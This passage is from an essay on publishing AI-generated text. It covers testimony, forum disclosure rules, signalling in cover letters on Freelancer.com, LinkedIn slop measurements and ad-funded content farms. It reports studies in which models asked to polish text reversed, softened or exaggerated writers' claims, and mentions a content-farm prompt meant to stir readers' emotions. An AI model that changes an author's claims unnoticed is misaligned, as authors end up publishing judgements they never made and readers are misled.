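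It is harder to explain why someone with so much to say needs a model to write it. Mills (2026), in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, encourages people to use models to find sources and check facts, but holds that once their thinking is clear, they can and should write the text themselves. Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, a reply that names Claude as co-author, argues that one form of the practice is worth defending. One commenter on the testimony essay says that making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has.

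The commenter is right, though it matters who the readers are. A doctoral student in the same discussion describes sending a supervisor rough mathematical notes and getting back a version rewritten by a model, which looked like a publication but garbled the ideas. Someone who already understood the ideas had no use for the polish, though a reader new to the subject might have found the rough notes unreadable.

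### The argument from testimony

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, makes the fullest case that publishers of generated text are not speaking through it. The argument has four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the thinking that produced the words, even more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, no such thinking lies behind a language model's text.
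3. Generated text therefore can't do for communication what human text does.
4. So people shouldn't share it as though someone had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT opens by arguing that text does not "screen off" thought, meaning that even after you have read a text, learning about the thinking behind it can tell you something more. This answers an objection to the first step, which is that readers interact only with the text, so if two people publish exactly the same words, it seems not to matter how each of them arrived at those words.

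Suppose two identical articles about backups both say the writer learned "the hard way", but one writer spent a weekend rebuilding a lost database and the other typed a prompt. A reader must treat the articles alike unless they know how each was produced. A reader who does know should take the phrase seriously only in the first, and might write to its author to ask what went wrong.

The second step is the most disputed, but the argument can work without it. One commenter on the essay points out that even if models have minds, their output "is not your testimony". A lawyer may have excellent reasons for every line of a statement that a client signs, but those reasons are the lawyer's, and the client may be unable to give them.

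Much of the essay describes how people use each other's testimony. They remember who has been right, and about what. If the developer's advice turns out to be bad, readers should trust the developer less about databases. TsviBT objects to people who try to avoid this loss of trust by saying afterwards that the text was only AI output. Readers also ask for examples, the possibilities the writer rejected, and the claims the writer is least sure of. The developer could probably answer such questions about monthly restores, but not about configuration files.

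People also trace claims to their source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David decides that a group should ostracise Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Suppose that each accusation from an independent witness would multiply the odds that Alice is untrustworthy by five. David thinks the odds have risen 25-fold, but Eve's word justifies a factor of only about five. Generated articles can lead readers to the same mistake. A hundred posts that recommend monthly restores look like the experience of a hundred developers, but they may all repeat what one model learned from the same few manuals.

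TsviBT then asks what reason anyone could have to publish generated text. If it contains something surprising that the publisher hasn't investigated, they don't know it is true and shouldn't post it. If they have investigated it, they can write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, there is no point in posting it. TsviBT's last two claims are too strong. Plenty of people understand a subject thoroughly but write about it badly, and an unsurprising reminder to test a backup could still save somebody's data.

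### Proofs, mixtures and careless humans

Readers value a lot of writing for its accuracy and don't much care who produced it. One commenter on the testimony essay contrasts two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Readers could easily check the number, so it would be just as valuable if it came from a model. The second collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if a model had made them up.

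In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude about any of the steps.

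The writer Robin Sloan was more impressed by the note that announced the proof. In *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) praises the note's evident passion and says that people can use all the AI they want in a project if they write about it like this. Sloan liked the note because somebody clearly cared about the work, whereas the code would be just as good if nobody had cared about it.

Another reply is that most serious users of these tools neither write everything themselves nor publish whatever the tool produces. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as the person changes more of the text. The essay also suggests that a better measure is whether the person *would* have changed the text on finding something wrong with it. An engineer who checks a sentence against the records and leaves it alone has endorsed it, because the engineer would have cut it if it hadn't matched them. A developer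 who skims the same sentence would have left it in whether or not it matched. Sloan quotes the researcher Max Kreminski, who uses the phrase "the dearth of the author" for what happens when people produce a lot of text while making few creative decisions.

Even heavily assisted writing can contain real testimony. Buck, a LessWrong author, put a draft through Claude Opus 4.1, substantially edited the result, and published it. A commenter on the testimony essay cited two sentences from Buck's post that would be worthless if a model had invented them, including one about Buck's unsupervised time online as a teenager. Buck had posted the original draft, which contained both sentences word for word. Nobody could have established this from the finished post, so authors have good reason to keep their drafts.

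Other commenters think the essay blames models for an old human failing. One would replace the whole essay with the advice to check dubious sources before citing them, and considers recent models more reliable than most people. TsviBT partly concedes the point by admitting to having shared an alarming report about lead in food supplements without looking into the context. A person who passes on a rumour fails the same standard, so the argument is against asserting what one hasn't examined, whether or not a model wrote it.

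But models make that easier. A participant in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a discussion on a forum for the programming language Swift, observes that most people feel they are lying when they write something convincing that they can't back up, which holds them back. It is much easier to leave the same sentence unquestioned when a model produces it.

### Neel Nanda's dictated posts

LessWrong's moderators drew on the testimony essay in 2026 when they required authors to label text that a model had written or substantially edited. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they explained that such text misinforms readers about what the author believes. When asked about a confident claim, an author may have to reply that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident.

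Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, objected in the comments. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of past writing and instructions to preserve the author's voice, and edits the result. Under the rule as written, several of Nanda's popular posts would have needed a label that many readers would take to mean "slop". Nanda suggested that authors instead declare that they stand by the content "as much as if I’d written it myself". Nanda also said that anything false the model added about the author would be cut.

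A moderator replied, "I basically don’t trust people to correctly make this call". New users often made such declarations above posts that were substantially slop. When Nanda asked whether experienced authors judged this better, the moderator said they did, but still got it wrong too often. Another commenter who dictates posts had never noticed the model insert or omit a point. When someone asked what the clean-up involved, the commenter said it was mostly removing stutters, but added, "I will need to look at the exact details".

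The two sides then largely agreed. The moderators hadn't had dictation in mind and were happy to exempt it if the later editing was light. They also found nothing to object to in the four posts Nanda had linked. One moderator proposed a sensible test, which is whether the author can face the question "Why are you so confident?" without discovering that they don't endorse the claim. Nanda's process seems to meet it, because Nanda dictates the argument and then checks the result for false statements.

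But the moderators also relied on the posts' low scores from an AI detector and on the fact that they didn't feel sloppy. Both are evidence about style but give little evidence of whether the author believes the text, since a model could change a claim without leaving a stylistic trace. The moderators cited their experience of reading submissions but gave no figures for how often authors misjudge what they endorse.

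One moderator worried less about false statements than about authors implying, by publishing a post, that each statement in it is interesting and a worthwhile part of the conversation. The developer might believe all forty claims in the article without ever having considered whether thirty-eight of them were worth a reader's time.

Academic journals already use declarations like the one Nanda proposed. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) includes a statement that its author used AI for language editing, translation and criticism, verified the citations, revised every final formulation, and accepts full responsibility. Readers then know whom to blame and which checks to expect, but the declaration can't prove that the checks happened. Claiming authorship is even weaker evidence. *I, Robot?* describes research by Draxler and colleagues on what they call the "AI Ghostwriter Effect",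 in which people declare themselves the authors of generated text that they don't feel is theirs.

### How editing changes what a writer says

There is some evidence that people approve text that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. A model then wrote another paragraph on each question from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers made changes only 23 percent of the time, mostly small ones, and preferred the model's version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

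About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, the writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group about this tendency did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Giving the model the writer's whole paragraph instead of only a rating roughly halved the distortions.

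The AI versions may have distorted the writers' views less than this result suggests. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion by comparing the impression each AI version gave with the impression given by the writer's own paragraph, and some people express their views badly. Just over half of the writers who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. The writers also had little at stake, and the models dated from mid-2025. Still, the writers left the AI text untouched three times out of four, and warnings made no difference, so it is hard to believe that most of them had examined it closely.

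Models can also reverse a writer's point. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, to three small models from 2025. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct only the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's claim, so it no longer supported the conclusion. Haiku then added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

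The models also had a teacher's comments on each essay, which may have led them to change more than the grammar. The study's main measure of change, the distance between numerical representations of two texts, can't distinguish a reversed argument from a thorough rewording. The example shows that such changes can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Newer models seem to change an author's claims less when asked only to polish the text. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications, although the six examined more closely still softened between 3 and 11 percent of claims. When asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra softened 38 percent of the original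 claims and retracted 7.9 percent, in effect telling readers that the paper had not shown what it claimed. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent and retracted 0.4 percent.

Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, though most of the added qualifications were redundant. A careful author would be grateful for the corrections, but an author who doesn't notice them publishes a judgement they never made.

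The political paragraphs came out more confident and the scientific ones more cautious, so writers can't correct for such changes by assuming that models always shift a text in the same direction. In another part of their work, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a model for an essay about whether money brings happiness were more likely to end up neutral, but these people had chosen to rely on it and may have cared less to begin with.

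A changed word is also harder to spot when everything around it has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the meaning had survived, first in these passages and then in versions where another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in the first test and 60 of 77 in the second. In one case it mentioned the change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage.

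All four models made more mistakes on the reworded passages, even though many of these seemed to contain further changes of meaning, which gave the models more reasons to object. The judges were models, so the experiment doesn't measure what human authors miss, but an author comparing two versions of a page faces the same task. Telling the models to check each claim's certainty, frequency and scope helped a great deal. Three then approved at most one altered passage each, and the fourth approved 19 of 80.

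An author can do the same by checking each claim in the new version against the old one. Nanda has a recording to compare with the finished post, and the engineer has six pages of notes. The developer has only the 40-word prompt, so they can check the rest of the article only against what they know about backups.

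## Effort as a sign of quality, and what happened to job applications

Checking every claim in a generated draft takes effort, and many readers think writers owe them some effort. The blogger jamescosullivan, in *I am so f**king sick of AI slop*, describes an "implicit social contract" under which writers work to organise their thoughts and readers work to take them in. An applicant for a doctorate who submits a chatbot's personal statement breaks this contract, as does a colleague who sends round a generated memo or anyone who posts slop on LinkedIn. The blogger calls the technology a "staggering achievement" but objects to people who put their names to whatever it produces, arguing that nobody has reason to care about reading a text that they didn't care enough to write.

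The argument has three premises:

1. Reading a text costs the reader time and attention.
2. A writer has a claim on that time only if the writer has put effort into the text.
3. Someone who pastes in a model's output has put in almost none.

The writer therefore has no claim on the reader's time. But the second premise can mean two things, and one withstands objections much better than the other.

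The objection may mean that writers owe readers effort. Suppose a manager types one line into a chatbot and sends the resulting four-page memo to twelve people who have to read it. Even if the memo is sensible, they may resent a manager who spent a minute on something that took them several hours in total to read. This argument is strongest for readers who can't just stop reading, such as employees and admissions committees. Nobody has to read the developer's article about backups, so it is hard to see why the developer would owe strangers that effort.

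Effort may instead be evidence that the text is worth reading. People seldom spend a day writing up something they think is pointless, so a reader who knows that an article took somebody a day has some reason to expect it to be worthwhile. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone owing anyone effort. If it is right, the resentment about the memo should disappear once the memo proves to be good.

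Two objections apply to both versions. First, effort doesn't make a text good. Amateur mathematicians have spent years on proofs that the circle can be squared, which is impossible, and their labour shows only that they were sincere. Second, text that takes little effort can be very useful. A water company may spend ten seconds filling in a template to tell its customers to boil their water until Friday, and no customer feels cheated.

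These objections count more strongly against the idea that writers owe readers effort. The water company treated its customers well without working hard, and a manager who spends an hour polishing a pointless memo still wastes people's time. When people have to read a text, its writer seems to owe them care in making it worth their time. That usually takes some effort, but the effort can go into checking rather than wording, as it did for the engineer with six pages of notes.

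Effort can be evidence of quality, though it sometimes misleads, and it matters mainly before anyone has read the text. A reader who has finished an article about backups and found it clear and correct has learned more about its quality than the hours spent writing it could show, except where it makes claims the reader can't check. So low effort is a reason not to start an article, but a much weaker reason to condemn one that the reader has already finished and liked. Still, readers seem to consider effort even after reading. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, those who guessed that a story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more.

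Readers inferred a writer's effort from length, polish and detail, all of which a model now supplies in seconds. It is hard to test how reliable that inference was for essays, because nobody keeps a record of which essayists turned out to be worth reading. Employers do keep records of how the people they hired turned out, and economists have used them to study cover letters.

### Why a signal has to cost some people more than others

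The economist Michael Spence published the standard account of costly signals in 1973. A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because the act is harder for people who lack that quality. Benzell and Fradkin give the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode with the economist Bo Cowgill. The tribe has no use for the dead lion, but it wants tough members, and tough people find lions easier to kill. Benzell adds that the test becomes too easy if the tribe gets guns.

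Suppose an employer can't tell able applicants from weak ones. An able applicant needs one hour to write a letter tailored to the job, while a weak one needs four because they have to look up what the job involves. Being picked out is worth three hours of work to either of them. The table shows what each gains from writing if the employer picks out everyone who sends a tailored letter.

| Applicant | Cost by hand | Gain by hand | Cost with a model | Gain with a model |
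|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 1 hour | 3 − 1 = 2 hours | 5 minutes | about 2.9 hours |
| Weak | 4 hours | 3 − 4 = −1 hour | 5 minutes | about 2.9 hours |

When applicants write by hand, only the able ones find it worthwhile to write a tailored letter. If five of ten applicants are able, the employer receives tailored letters from those five and is right to choose them. Nobody has a reason to behave differently, so the arrangement is stable.

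Once a model lets both kinds of applicant write a letter in five minutes, all ten write one. The employer now has ten tailored letters, but each sender has a 50 percent chance of being able, which is what the employer would have guessed without reading anything. The gains in the last column vanish because a letter that everyone sends doesn't help the employer identify the able applicants. Applicants keep sending letters anyway, since the employer may take a missing one as a bad sign.

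A cover letter signals ability only if the reward justifies the effort of writing it for able applicants but not for weak ones. Requiring a lot of effort isn't enough. If the letter took everyone two hours, everyone would write it, and if it took everyone five hours, nobody would. Similarly, readers who complain that nobody worked on an article have the reason slightly wrong. They have lost the difference in effort between writers who know the subject and writers who don't. Someone who had rebuilt a lost database could once describe it in detail in an afternoon, while someone who never had would have needed days of research to sound equally convincing, and most people wouldn't have bothered.

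Each able applicant in the example saves 55 minutes. If the employer could find another way to identify able applicants, everyone might be better off without the letters.

### What employers learned from cover letters

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this account on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers around the world compete for them. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter. Using internal records provided by the site, they studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, and the 2.7 million applications those jobs received between January 2021 and July 2024.

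To measure tailoring, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals on nine criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood what the task was for. The other four were general, such as clear English and a tone that didn't resemble spam. If *C* is the total for the five specific criteria (at most 10) and *G* the total for the four general ones (at most 8), the score is

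*s* = (18/28) × (2*C* + *G*),

which runs from 0 to 18. A proposal got no points for *C* if it was almost identical to another that the same worker had sent. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT appeared, employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals. An applicant whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher had the same advantage in getting the job as one who bid $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Employers cared about the five specific criteria, but the four general ones made no reliable difference.

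Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal was more tailored, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, applicants took only about a minute and a half to read the advertisement, write a proposal and send it. Even a minute or two of effort can evidently be a useful signal, provided that careless applicants won't spend that long.

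By the spring of 2024, tailoring had lost much of its usefulness as a sign of quality. In April 2023 the site had introduced a tool that wrote a proposal in one click from the advertisement and the worker's profile, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Average tailoring scores rose from 5.2 to 7.5 overall, and to 11.9 for proposals written with the tool. The value of a standard deviation of tailoring fell from $26 to $15. Each extra point had previously been associated with a 1.7-percentage-point increase in the chance of a five-star finish, but that association was no longer detectable.

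Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but a tailored letter was no longer a sign that the worker had spent that time. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that had taken longer scored slightly lower, perhaps because workers who edited the draft removed some of what matched the advertisement.

Language models may also have changed which jobs employers outsourced and how well people did them, so comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of the change in letters. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market before ChatGPT, used the data to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest pay they would accept, and simulated the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to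 need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage once employers had little besides price to judge applicants by. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were almost as well off as before, because they paid less for worse workers.

The 19 percent drop comes from a simulation of an extreme case, and nobody has observed it. The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from letters, although in 2024 they were still willing to pay $15 for a more tailored one. It also relies on an estimate that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, account for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. If employers can learn more from work histories, able workers have another way to stand out.

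*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines whether employers did turn to work histories, using 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same site from January to September 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the new writing tool, and they all got it on the same day. The researchers could therefore compare how letters changed for workers with and without access, a method called difference-in-differences. This comparison removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a seasonal one.

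Their measure of tailoring is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's. It counts the words a letter shares with the advertisement and gives rare words more weight, so sharing "WordPress" raises the score more than sharing "website". Using the tool raised this score by 1.3 standard deviations, and one example suggests how. An employer wanted a section of a web page to scroll sideways and required that it work on a demonstration site. The tool's letter repeated the request in nearly the same words and said the applicant's method worked on the site, without describing any test. It scored 0.54, while a typical letter from before the tool scored about 0.11.

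After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an interested employer) weakened by 52 percent. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of a callback by about half a percentage point before the launch, from a base of 7 percent, and by a quarter of a point afterward. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before reduced the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and newcomers reduced it by a little over a quarter.

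Applicants who didn't use the tool were hurt too. The link fell by 70 percent for letters written with it and by 36 percent for the rest. Some of the second drop may come from applicants who used ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe. But an employer who can't tell which letters are generated has to discount them all, including those that took an evening to write. Careful writers whose articles get an "ai;dr" are in the same position.

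Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link to callbacks grew by 22 percent. Those scores come from past jobs on the site, so the shift favours established workers over newcomers, who may have had little to offer besides a good letter.

It is less clear whether the tool helped the people who used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) reported in the abstract of an earlier version that access raised callback rates. They now estimate a rise of 5.2 percent but call it only suggestive, because it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Weaker writers gained the most in tailoring, as one would expect if the tool was closing the gap between applicants.

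Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed, or in workers' pay. This only partly contradicts the simulation, because an employer who hires the cheaper of two applicants still fills the job, and the data couldn't show whether a better applicant had missed out. But the simulation also predicted lower wages, and the study found no drop in the five months after the launch. Either the letters still carried enough information about applicants, or employers relied on reputation instead.

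Effort may still have mattered among workers who used the tool. They sent more than three quarters of its drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three more minutes on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is a large difference when the average chance was 0.44 percent. Workers probably spend longer on applications for the jobs that suit them best, so the extra time may not have caused the offers. Before the tool, employers had hoped to find these well-suited workers by reading the letters.

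### When AI makes able people easier to spot

Galdin and Silbert assume that models make it easy for everyone to write a good letter. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the paper that Cowgill discusses in the podcast of the same name, show that the result can go the other way if able people get more out of the model. They write the quality of an application as

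*s* = *a* + *e* + *Gb* + *ε*,

where *a* is the effort the applicant puts in, *e* is their expertise, *b* is how much AI improves their application, and *ε* is luck. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The employer sees only *s* and wants to know *e*.

Suppose an expert's application would rate 8 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's and 4 to the novice's, they rate 9 and 8, and a little luck is enough to reverse their order. If it adds 4 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they rate 12 and 5, and the employer can tell them apart more easily than before.

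Whether AI helps employers identify experts depends on the covariance of *e* and *b*, which measures whether people with more expertise tend to get a bigger boost. The covariance has to be more than slightly positive, because equally expert people benefit by different amounts. These differences blur the signal, so experts have to gain enough more than novices to make up for the blurring. In principle, AI would also help employers if it made experts' applications much worse, because employers could then look for the bad ones, but Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens much.

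In experiments run in 2023, people with experience in data science or consulting wrote pitches for a job they were qualified for and one they weren't, then improved them with ChatGPT. Recruiters estimated how likely each writer was to have the relevant experience, knowing whether the writer had had access to AI. In a parallel experiment, people with investing experience evaluated pitches for business ideas. AI increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent and made them 6 to 9 percent more eager to obtain more expensive evidence, such as background checks. ChatGPT improved experts' pitches a little and novices' pitches a lot.

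Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and evaluators became better at recognising the experts. A plausible reason is that poor English had been hiding the experts' knowledge. ChatGPT could also fix a novice's English, but the novice had no expertise to reveal. This is the best evidence in favour of people who use a model because they find writing hard, and it suggests that an employer who bans AI from applications may lose some good candidates.

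The size of the effects shouldn't be taken literally. Benzell and Fradkin point out that the writers were participants in a paid online study and weren't really looking for jobs, and Cowgill agrees that the experiment is a proof of concept. Models have also improved greatly since 2023 and may now make up for a lack of expertise better than ChatGPT could then, which would lower the covariance. Cowgill suggests that the covariance also depends on the task. Many able applicants already write cover letters that are close to the best possible, so only the others have much room to improve. A task with no obvious upper limit, such as analysing a difficult dataset, might allow the most capable people to pull further ahead.

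*Labor market signals* (2026), by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports two experiments with job seekers and recruiters. In the first, recruiters judged cover letters without knowing which applicants had been able to use a language model. Access improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, and reduced grammatical errors, but it also led to longer words, which made the letters harder to read. It didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of a letter, which influence recruiters less.

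That result suggests recruiters were already looking past the polish. The second experiment used recruiters from the online panel Prolific, according to the AEA RCT Registry. When they learned which letters involved AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Honest labels could therefore restore some of the value letters used to have, but applicants who use AI have good reason not to disclose it. Zaccaria, one of the four researchers, expects the effects on hiring to grow because the applicants used ChatGPT 3.5, an early and much weaker model (quoted in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*).

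Letters also show how much an applicant wants the job. An economist writing in Knowledge at Wharton says firms may have to sort through 250 or more candidates for a role, and letters used to indicate interest as well as quality. In the podcast, Fradkin doubts that cover letters ever revealed much skill and argues that they show whether someone took the time. A model makes interest harder to judge, even if it leaves skill visible, because an applicant can now write tailored letters to fifty firms in less than an afternoon.

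Readers of essays miss this second kind of information. Someone who spent a weekend writing an article about backups must have thought the subject was worth the time. The article might still have been wrong, but a reader choosing among thousands had a small reason to try it.

### Articles and posts that are meant to impress employers

People also write in public to get noticed. The developer with the 40-word prompt wanted a portfolio article because they were applying for infrastructure jobs, and much of what professionals post on LinkedIn has a similar purpose. Unlike a cover letter, such writing reaches many people who aren't hiring anyone, and if it is empty, they waste time reading something meant to impress someone else.

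LinkedIn has a great deal of generated text. Pangram, which makes software to detect it, analysed about a million posts that people had scanned with its browser extension. The figures below, which The Decoder reproduces, are for April to June 2026 and give the share of posts that the software classified as entirely AI-generated.

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
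|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts scanned and nearly two thirds of those flagged. The flagged posts don't include text that people had drafted or edited with AI. On X, a quarter of the long articles were fully generated and another 23 percent were AI-assisted, according to 404 Media. Long posts were more likely to be generated than short ones everywhere but Substack, which suggests that people seldom bother to generate a short comment. Length used to be one of the better signs of effort, but on these platforms it has become a reason for suspicion.

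The percentages may not hold for each platform as a whole, because the data came, according to ThePrint, from users of the extension who had agreed to share their scans. People who install a detector may have unusual feeds, or may scan posts that already look suspicious. Detectors also make mistakes. An earlier analysis by a rival company, Originality AI, found a higher share on LinkedIn, with over 54 percent of longer English posts classed as generated by October 2024 (Mind Matters' *Study* quotes *Wired*'s report). The difference doesn't show that the share has since fallen, because Originality AI used different software and counted anything over 100 words as long.

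LinkedIn encouraged AI-generated writing before trying to reduce it, offering paying members tools that rewrote posts, profiles and messages. On July 30, 2026, it added a button labelled "Seems like AI slop" to the options on each post. 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* remarks that the wording is blunt and that the company could have asked whether a post seemed AI-generated. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026), LinkedIn also replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one that only proofreads.

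Hari Srinivasan, the company's chief product officer, said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", so LinkedIn would use the clicks to adjust the software that selects what members see. He also said that using AI isn't always bad, since many people refine their thoughts with it, and that the button would help let authors know when a post sounded "inauthentic". Telling authors how a post sounded is a sensible use for the button, because a click records one reader's impression and can't establish who or what wrote the post. People who write stiffly or in a second language may be told that they sound like a machine even though they wrote every word themselves.

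Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that more than a million people clicked the button in its first two weeks, out of more than 1.3 billion registered members. Srinivasan also said that posts the company classifies as slop were getting 40 percent fewer views than a few weeks earlier. LinkedIn decides both which posts count as slop and how widely to show them, so we can infer from the drop that it is showing them less, but not whether readers who see them like them any less than human-written posts.

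Even LinkedIn's staff may find it hard to stop using AI to write posts. When a LinkedIn executive announced that the company would start detecting AI-generated posts and showing them to fewer people, Pangram's software classified the announcement as AI-generated, according to PPC Land.

There is much less evidence about why people post generated text. Detectors classify the wording, and the same wording could come from a job seeker, a consultant looking for clients, an executive whose staff run the account, or someone who enjoys having followers. jamescosullivan thinks exchanging generated posts and replies benefits nobody except the platform. Many people who post must disagree, or they wouldn't bother, but these measurements don't show how many hope to impress an employer or whether any employer was impressed. On other sites, the aim may be advertising income.

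The cover-letter studies are the closest evidence about technical blogs and portfolio articles, but the comparison is loose. Researchers in both Freelancer.com studies measured how closely applicants' letters fitted a particular job advertisement, and a portfolio article isn't addressed to any job. The same reasoning should still apply, because such articles were impressive because people without experience found them hard to write. If employers can no longer assume that, the developer's article will do little for the developer, and it will also lower the value of articles by people who did the work. People who were blogging before ChatGPT appeared have an advantage, because a post that has been online since 2019 can't have come from it. Like a new freelancer with no reviews, a graduate who starts a blog in 2026 has no such archive.

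Employers can look for tests that are still hard for people without the skill. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs, and short contracts in which someone does the first tenth of the work before the employer commits to the rest. All of these demand more from an employer than reading a letter does. For the developer, the test could be to restore a backup file on a laptop within half an hour while the interviewer watches.

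## Articles made to attract traffic

The developer published an article about backups, hoping to get a job. If the page also carried advertisements, it would earn a little money from each visit, whether or not the article impressed the visitor. A publisher who relies on advertising income can profit from generated text that nobody admires.

### How an article pays for itself

When someone opens a page that carries advertising, their browser requests ads for the empty spaces. Advertisers' software bids for the spaces in a fraction of a second, and the publisher gets a share of the winning bids. Publishers usually average this income into one figure, the revenue per thousand page views. The number of views an article needs to cover its cost is then

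views needed = 1,000 × cost per article ÷ revenue per thousand views.

At $5 per thousand views, an article by a writer who charges $50 breaks even at 10,000 views, while a generated article that costs 5 cents breaks even at 10.

These figures are illustrative, but real generated articles are also cheap. DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where online ads appear, found a network of more than 200 generated sites whose operators spent less than $2.25 on each article page, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). At $5 per thousand views, such a page would recover its cost in fewer than 450 views. In 2024, a reporter for 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that published 53 articles in a day. At that pace, and with no further costs, the average cost would fall to 23 cents an article within a month.

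Low costs favour quantity over quality. With $1,000, a publisher can buy 20 articles from people or 20,000 generated ones. Suppose the human articles are much better and average 15,000 views each, while the generated ones average 50. The human articles bring in $1,500, for a profit of $500, and the generated ones bring in $5,000, for a profit of $4,000.

The publisher can't afford to read the articles either. An editor who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each generated article adds $5 to its cost, which raises the break-even point from 10 views to 1,010. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with a stray piece of formatting code that anyone who glanced at the first line would have deleted. The code was almost certainly left over from a model's output.

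A page earns its money before the visitor can judge it, though better articles would still pay if they brought readers back. A study by He and Govindan found that sites with mostly AI-generated text made less effort to keep their readers. Only 3.1 percent had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6 percent of other sites, and they were less likely to use newsletter tools.

Nobody has to mean what is written in the articles, either. The network that DoubleVerify found published articles that often made no sense, and its operators had left their prompts visible in the sites' code. One prompt included the instruction to "inject real emotion (fear, anger, shock, relief) into every paragraph". Whoever wrote it wanted to affect readers but told them nothing, like the man who planted the handkerchief in Grice's example.

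Some generated articles make money without human readers. The researchers He and Govindan found 32 near-identical sites with no ads. The sites' articles linked to other sites, whose owners paid for the links because search engines rank a page higher when more pages link to it.

### Content farms before language models

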